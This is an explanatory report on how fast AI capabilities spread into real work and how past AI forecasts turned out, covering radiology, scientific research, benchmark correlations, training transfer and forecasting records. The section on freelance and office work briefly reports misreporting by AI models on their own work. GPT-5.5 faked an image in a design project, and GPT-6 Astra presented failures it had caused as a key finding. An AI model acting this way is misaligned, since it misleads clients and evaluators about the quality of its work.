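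Law and insurance would limit the use of even a model that read scans perfectly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the reading instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases (1/(1 − 0.36)). The saving would probably be even larger for the many radiologists who now read scans remotely all day. But doctors order more scans when scans are cheaper and faster. When one Canadian hospital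 replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% on CT scans. American hospitals made the same switch in the early 2000s, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. More scans also require more people to run the machines, and the San Francisco Bay Area is now short of 600 imaging technologists, as O'Donnell and Jones (2026) note in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

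People who expect slow change often cite radiology, but they disagree about what it shows. Narayanan says the profession's projected growth does not seem to come from any identified ability in which radiologists outperform AI. Mousa's first explanation is that the models lack ability, because they do worse in hospitals than on tests. If Mousa is right, radiology partly reflects the limits Marcus described, and better models would remove part of the delay. The physician rule and the insurers' exclusions support Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly, because they would remain even if the models improved.

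Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis. Read that way, his prediction largely held on tests but was too early for hospitals. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong either way, because the need for radiologists also depends on law, demand for scans and the rest of the job, which image benchmarks don't measure.

### The scientists' backlog

Scientists can use AI for much of their work without a regulator's permission, so scientific research is an example of what happens when legal barriers are low. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 British and American scientists. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, which they mainly spent on more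 research. Many also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that AI's output needed substantial checking.

A hypothetical laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. AI then doubles the hypotheses to 20, but the laboratory has the staff and equipment to test just 12. It completes only 20% more tests, and its backlog grows by eight hypotheses a month. The extra hypotheses are still useful if AI also helps pick the 12 most promising.

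In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés described a problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system, and within two days it had ranked five explanations. The top one was the explanation his team had spent most of a decade working to prove and had not yet published. Having it at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to do the experiments.

Google sells AI, and the seven hours are the scientists' own estimate. The answers about backlogs are easier to trust because they hardly flatter the product. OpenAI's data are consistent with those answers. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. These tasks are useful, but experiments will still limit the speed of progress in any field where they are the slowest step.

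### If AI does the reorganising

The comparison with electricity may not hold, because engineers had to plan factories around the electric motor, while AI could in principle do that kind of planning itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out the argument that a highly capable system could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment. People who expect slow change reply that approval, liability, infrastructure and organised opposition would delay such a system however capable it was.

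The size of the effect depends on how much of the delay consists of work that AI can do. If a transition involves *F* years that AI cannot shorten and *W* years of work that AI can do *k* times faster, its length in years is

F + W/k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transition would take 20 years without AI, and that AI does its share of the work ten times faster. The transition still takes 9.2 years if AI can do 12 years' worth of the work, and 3.8 years if it can do 18 years' worth. Rewriting software and redesigning office work belong in *W*, the part AI can speed up. Following patients through a drug trial belongs mostly in *F*, the part it can't, and so does Medicare's rule until people change it.

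So far there is little direct evidence that AI does this work. People who expect rapid change often point to the speed of adoption. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five to reach. This shows that AI spreads easily through equipment people already own, but not that it reorganises the firms that use it. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work.

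Institutions can also adapt when someone accepts the risk. American regulators allow a program called IDx-DR to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, and its maker compensates clinics for damages if the program makes a mistake when used as directed. But people negotiated that arrangement, and it covers one disease, in adults, with good-quality photographs.

AI companies face few of these barriers. They can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish it, without a licence or a new building. This is why AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, has superintelligence emerging inside a laboratory before most of the economy has adapted. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can get so far in isolation. They think models have already learned most of what they can from the internet and now have to learn from use in the world, as self-driving cars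 did over decades. If so, AI should improve most slowly in the fields where people are slowest to adopt it.

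## Whether gains in one kind of task carry over to others

Developers find it easiest to improve AI at verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and code. These gains may come with improvement in other kinds of task, which is called transfer. If transfer is strong, AI that gets better at mathematics will also get better at medicine and law; otherwise, developers will have to work on each field separately.

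Researchers study transfer in two ways. Some collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and check whether the same models do well everywhere. Others train a model on one kind of task and test it on another kind. Comparing scores takes fewer resources and covers far more tasks, but only a training experiment can show that learning one skill improves another.

### One score for many tests

Suppose four models take a mathematics test and a coding test, with these invented results.

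| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The mean on each test is 50. The squared distances of the scores from the mean, a measure of how much the scores vary, add up to 4,000. Suppose someone knows only each model's average and guesses that score for both tests. The guesses are right for C and D and off by 10 points on each test for A and B, so the squared errors add up to 400. One number per model therefore accounts for 90% of the variation.

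Principal component analysis does the same for any number of tests. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation, called the first principal component. It then finds a second sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the example, the best weights are equal, so the first component amounts to the average. When one component accounts for much of the variation across many benchmarks, researchers call it a general capability factor.

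The size of that share depends on how strongly the tests correlate, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If *n* tests vary equally and every pair has the same correlation *r*, then

share of the first component = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

In the table, *n* is 2 and *r* is 0.8, so the share is again 90%. With many tests, the share is close to *r*.

Language models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, whereas people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Using factor analysis, Ilić and Gignac also found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation and correlated most strongly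 with a group of mathematics questions. They cautioned that the figure may be inflated because their tests were more alike than those in a full human intelligence battery and did not cover spatial ability.

Other samples give similar results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among 77 models, and three components together accounted for about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

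In late 2025, Epoch AI analysed the data behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks, and found a lower share. The first component accounts for about half the variation, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The lower figure makes sense because these benchmarks include video, computer use and games as well as written questions. In Epoch AI's separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and only somewhat lower, at 0.68, between those in different categories.

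Beyond the general factor, Epoch AI also found a second, much smaller component that separated models good at working as agents, for example by operating a computer, from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched Anthropic's known priorities. The company had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

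The number of factors also depends on which tests and models researchers choose. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one that found three factors and another that found only one.

### Why models improve at everything at once

A general capability factor can appear even if no skill helps any other. Suppose each developer spends its budget on separate training material for every test, so that a bigger budget raises all of a model's scores equally. Everything else that affects a score is specific to one test. The correlation between any two tests is then

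r = Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(E))

where Var(B) is the variation in scores that comes from budgets and Var(E) is the variation specific to a test. If budgets cause three times as much variation as everything else, *r* is 0.75. That is close to what Ilić and Gignac found, yet in this example learning mathematics does nothing for coding.

Differences in models' ages, like differences in spending, make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, so benchmarks that span many years will correlate strongly whatever they test.

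Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, which developers do because customers want them all. AI has had examples of both. AlphaGo could only play Go, while language models learned many tasks from ordinary web text. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world.

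Ruan and colleagues compared models within families, where a developer uses much the same recipe at several sizes. They included only models that had received no further training after the initial training on text. In each family, the general score rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Special effort on particular tests can hardly explain this, since the recipe stayed much the same. A larger training run on the same kind of text improved many skills at once, without separate work on each. This doesn't show that learning mathematics helps with law, because a larger model may simply learn more from both mathematical and legal texts.

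### Training on one skill and testing others

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers train an existing model further on one subject and measure how its performance on other subjects changes. Many use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most models' gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. Whether gains carried over seemed to depend more on the training method than on the model's size. To check this, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a coding benchmark from 29.7% to 40.6%, and on difficult science questions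 from 42.6% to 57.7%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions raised the science score almost as much, but lowered the coding score to 21.9% and the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%.

This seemed to show that gains carry over to other tasks, at least with reinforcement learning. Then Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used mathematics problems from the same collection to train both Qwen3-14B and a model from Google's Gemma family. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

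| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Contest coding | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

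Both models got better at mathematics, but on four of the other five tests one model improved and the other got worse. Qwen also became worse at following instructions, although Huan and colleagues had seen a slight improvement with the same base model. No one could have predicted these other results from the mathematics scores alone.

Cheng and colleagues explain these results by dividing each answer into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training on mathematics makes the strategies that solved mathematical problems more common. In the idealised version of their theory, the model ends up using only those strategies, in the same relative proportions as before. Suppose that before training, a model uses algebra 50% of the time on a new task, exhaustive search 30% and rough estimation 20%, and that mathematical training favours algebra and search. After training, the chance of picking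 the right strategy rises from 30% to 37.5% (30/80) if the new task requires search, but falls from 20% to zero if it requires estimation.

The trained Qwen model's answers are consistent with this. On 240 questions, it used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. On one set of contest problems from 2024, it solved 33% at the first attempt, up from 16%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 83%, while the untrained model solved 90%. Training made correct answers more frequent here without widening the range of problems the model could solve, though on one planning task it did both.

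Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies solved mathematics problems, and a program checked their answers. Others answered open-ended requests, and a second model that had learned which responses people prefer scored their answers.

| Test | Before | After mathematics | After conversation |
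|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Conversation training improved mathematics about as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training improved conversation less than half as much as conversation training did. This is evidence against the hope that progress on verifiable tasks will be enough to improve performance on open-ended ones. Conversation training can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics, so it probably brought out skills that the model had already picked up from text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this reading. It studied six fields and found that mathematics, coding and science, which models see often in their original training, gained readily from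 training in other fields.

Transfer between similar tasks is more dependable. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside coding benchmarks they tried. The largest gain was on projects that take hours, which the training had not included, though this meant completing five of 20 projects instead of one.

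Before the training, the model had usually come close to succeeding. On one benchmark, its typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In the examples that Mehta and colleagues read, the trained model kept track of every requirement and checked its work more thoroughly. They conclude that the training taught it to finish a job, since it already had most of the knowledge. That skill would be useful well beyond programming, and they cite their group's earlier work, in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%. All three work at Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, so they have an interest in the result.

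Most of these experiments used fairly small models and one or two subjects. Leading developers train much larger models on many subjects at once, and transfer may work differently in those models.

### How long a task AI can finish

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 60% on an easy test may take less ability than 20% on a hard one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses time as a common scale. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For software tasks, METR typically estimates that each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

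METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this measure to nine benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving software.

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
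| Self-driving | Measured in a different way | Doubling about every 20 months |

The absolute figures are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. AI was far worse at operating a computer than at writing code, but was improving at about the same rate. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. In 2025, a forecast based only on the current level of ability would have been too pessimistic about computer use, while a forecast that assumed every field was improving as fast as mathematics would have been far too optimistic about self-driving.

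METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it could examine only fields that had suitable benchmarks, and people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out. METR had also seen few fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up. On its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

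### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects well enough for a paying client to accept. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's work. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

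Better models account for only part of the rise, because by the time of the 15.8% result the Center for AI Safety had also given agents more professional software, larger budgets and a second agent to criticise each draft. The index is still better evidence of breadth than another coding record would be, because developers cannot easily train against it. The Center's own automated judge was too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge noticed only by opening the 3D model.

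The freelance results also show that time horizons are not a useful measure for every kind of work. On these projects, agents did no worse on work that takes people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The index is a single average, so it does not show how evenly the gains are spread across architecture, audio and the other kinds of work.

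Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. It marks each result against the standards it sets for employees, and a score of 100% means that it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models both scored 65% in the October 2026 round. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

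A month later, Epoch AI tested six newer models. Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly tied at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

This is consistent with the finding of a general factor. Models A and B in the invented table have the same average but are 20 points apart on each test. A general factor mostly reflects the large differences between weak and strong models, so it is least useful for choosing between two of the best. The better of the two can also change with the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but found it weak at software engineering.

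A new model that sets a record in mathematics is likely to beat its predecessor at most other tasks that benchmarks measure, mainly because its developer has probably also used more compute and trained it on those tasks. The mathematical training itself is likely to help with some coding and science, may do little for open-ended work, and can make the model worse at particular tasks. If developers stopped the other training, progress in mathematics probably would not keep other fields improving at the same rate.

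## How forecasts built on early successes turned out

Since the 1950s, people have used AI successes to predict further ones, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Some expected success in one area to spread to others much faster than it did. Others expected AI to stay weak in a field where it was still weak, regardless of progress elsewhere.

| Year | Evidence at the time | Forecast | Outcome |
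|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | A program had proved 38 known theorems in logic | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1997 |
| 1958 | A computer had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right | Its successors will walk, talk, see, write and be conscious | The machine could only classify simple images |
| 1997 | Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion | It may take 100 years for a program to beat people at Go | 2016 |
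| 2011 | Watson had won a quiz show | Watson will assist doctors, with products within two years | Products came but disappointed, and IBM sold the business in 2022 |
| 2012 | Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles with safety drivers | Ordinary people will ride in such cars within five years | Driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2014 | A Go program had beaten a professional with a four-stone head start | An even match will take perhaps ten years | Less than two years |
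| 2016 | Deep learning had mastered Atari games and Go | Practice on many games will lead towards general ability | General-purpose models came from text |
| 2021 | The best model scored 6.9% on contest mathematics | 12.7% by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 2022 | Models scored about 50% on the same test | A 2.3% or 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |

### Promises that came late

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had more reason for optimism than most people in the 1950s. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both took almost forty years. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question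 from the 1930s, and the next year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

The theorems that the Logic Theorist proved already had short proofs, and longer proofs are much harder to find. If a program has ten options at each step, a five-step proof is one of 100,000 possible sequences, and a 15-step proof is one of a million billion. Success with short proofs was therefore weak evidence that a program could find long ones, even within mathematics.

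The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a kind of network that Minsky and Papert later criticised. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a computer that had learned, after about 50 attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The newspaper also predicted that perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly. The machine Rosenblatt built had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights, according to the history in Communications of the ACM. More than fifty years later, deep networks with many more layers can recognise people and translate speech instantly.

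Within days of Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM announced a medical partnership and said it expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. MD Anderson, a leading cancer hospital in Texas, spent $62 million on a Watson-based adviser and shelved it without putting it into clinical use. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from another Watson product. Watson had won the quiz by finding answers that somebody had already written down. That method was of little use for the harder part of advising on cancer treatment, because the best treatment for a particular patient often isn't written down anywhere.

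In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Google's cars had by then covered 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. Some ordinary people did ride in them by 2017, with a safety driver on board, but the public could not ride without one until 2020, and only in part of Phoenix. In 2016, Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none had done so by then.

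The early mileage was impressive but too low to show that the cars were safe. If a car has no accidents in *n* miles, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its accident rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300,000 miles, that is one accident per 100,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that they killed no more people per mile than human drivers did. Forecasters had seen the cars handle ordinary traffic, but most of the remaining work was in rare situations.

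Some researchers also hoped that reinforcement learning on enough games would make a program generally capable. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs for training such agents. OpenAI said that an agent able to master unfamiliar ones quickly would be a major step towards general intelligence. The agents learned too slowly, and OpenAI abandoned the project. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI then, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that the field's focus on games had been a misstep. Generality came instead from training on text, and reinforcement learning became important again in 2024 as a way to improve models that had already learned from text. Its supporters were right that it mattered, but they should have started with text.

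### Surprises in Go and mathematics

A few months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. He had good reason to doubt that chess methods would carry over, since Go has far more possible moves. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that an even match with a top player was perhaps ten years away. His guess fitted the steady progress of Go programs but left out deep learning's success in image recognition. By the end of that year, two groups had trained image-recognition networks to predict experts' moves. AlphaGo combined such networks with search and beat a professional in October 2015. A forecast that applied AlexNet's success to Go would have been more accurate than one based on Go alone.

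The forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 are better evidence, because professional forecasters made them for money and gave exact numbers. Steinhardt (2022) compared them with the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. On MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests, the best model scored 6.9% in 2021. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, which would have roughly doubled the odds of a right answer. The actual score was 50.3%, an almost fourteenfold increase in the odds.

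This famous miss depended partly on luck. Google published the winning model, Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been somewhat too optimistic. But Minerva nearly reached the score they expected in 2025, so they would soon have been badly wrong anyway. A second group of forecasters, whom Steinhardt chose for their track record and paid about $2,500, did little better. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

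The same forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, but slightly overestimated progress on recognising pictures altered to fool the model.

After that first miss, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The website Metaculus did about as well, but some of the paid forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU result. These results, on only two benchmarks, are weak evidence that people can learn from a surprise.

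In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts on the topics and others superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. In 2025 the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 results. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across this and three other AI results, including those on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

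These four results should not count as separate failures, because anyone who missed the rapid improvement in language models would have got all four wrong. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters were also not pessimistic about every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

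### How researchers' dates moved after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between two large surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the years by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task, or in every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
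|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The transformer, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 all appeared between 2016 and 2022, but the date by which surveyed AI researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved only one year earlier over that period. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT was probably a large part of the reason, since anyone could try it, but GPT-4 appeared in the same period and the surveys cannot separate their effects.

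The researchers did not revise their forecasts for particular tasks as much. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, they moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. This difference is partly arithmetic, because a milestone expected within ten years can't move 13 years closer. But of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, researchers now expected 15 later than they had in 2016. The earlier date they now gave for all tasks together therefore looks more like a change in general impression than the sum of many separate judgements.

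The dates themselves are not very reliable. Half the participants named years for given probabilities, and the others gave probabilities for given years. The first group put human-level machines 17 years away and the second put them 34 years away, a bigger difference than the shift after ChatGPT. The dates in the two columns, for doing every task and for doing every job, are also about 70 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be close to doing every job. The direction of the shift is more reliable, since even the 34-year answer in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined answer in 2022.

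AI Impacts, the research group that runs these surveys, described the results of the next one as "sooner than we thought" in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In that survey, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a prize of a million dollars each (Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In 2025 a different panel of experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). OpenAI's AI solved one in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved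 math’s most famous problem*).

By May 2026, before those proofs, the panel's forecasts had changed only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Their median forecast for when a system could outdo most professionals at desk work was 2050.

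Forecasters who study AI full-time revise their dates faster. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists both new measurements and one model's "impressiveness" among the reasons. After trying Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long a task such an AI would have to manage from three years of human work to one. That may have been good judgement, but it means a single vivid success changed the forecast.

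A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecast. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers were reacting too little to each success, though they might still overreact to the next one.

### Test scores, money and jobs

Forecasters seem to underestimate how fast AI's test scores will rise and overestimate how fast AI will replace jobs. There is some evidence beyond the famous cases that they underestimate test scores. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's, but models had already reached 94% by September.

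The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
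| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath but too optimistic about how well AI would fix software. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected human-level machines by 2030. Forecasts of test scores are therefore not always too low, and low forecasts seem to be more common among people who doubt that recent progress will continue.

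The revenue forecast is also evidence against the idea that people overestimate AI's practical effects, since even this optimistic group expected barely half the revenue the companies earned. Todd adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the best-known prediction that expected change too soon, but other forecasts about jobs are harder to judge. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. More Americans had jobs ten years later. However, they had estimated which jobs machines could do and did not predict how many people would lose them. Readers often took the figure as a forecast of unemployment, which made it look more wrong than it was.

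Most of the forecasters Todd discusses did not expect large effects on employment by 2026, and there were none. So the failed forecasts of rapid job losses came mainly from prominent individuals rather than from panels. Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic about what AI would be able to do. Todd thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well.

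### Beyond the famous cases

People remember forecasts that were bold, made by someone famous or spectacularly wrong. If someone had said in 2016 that hospitals would still need radiologists in 2026, few people would quote it today. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it calls the loudest predictions. By September 2026, five had reached their target dates, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failures include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and a promise that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This list suggests that people overestimate AI, the opposite of what the 2022 tournament suggests. The table at the start of this section also consists of famous cases, so it can't show how often people overestimate or underestimate AI.

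Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to avoid this problem in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). From a collection of 257 predictions about AI, they analysed all 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, whether or not anyone remembered them. The most common prediction, regardless of when it was made, was that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon.

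Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. The column used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had made their prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Their method also reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date.

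According to Armstrong and Sotala, experts tend to judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast next year's test scores get this feedback, which may be why Steinhardt and Metaculus did well after the first miss. It may take decades to learn whether a forecast about the end of a profession was right.

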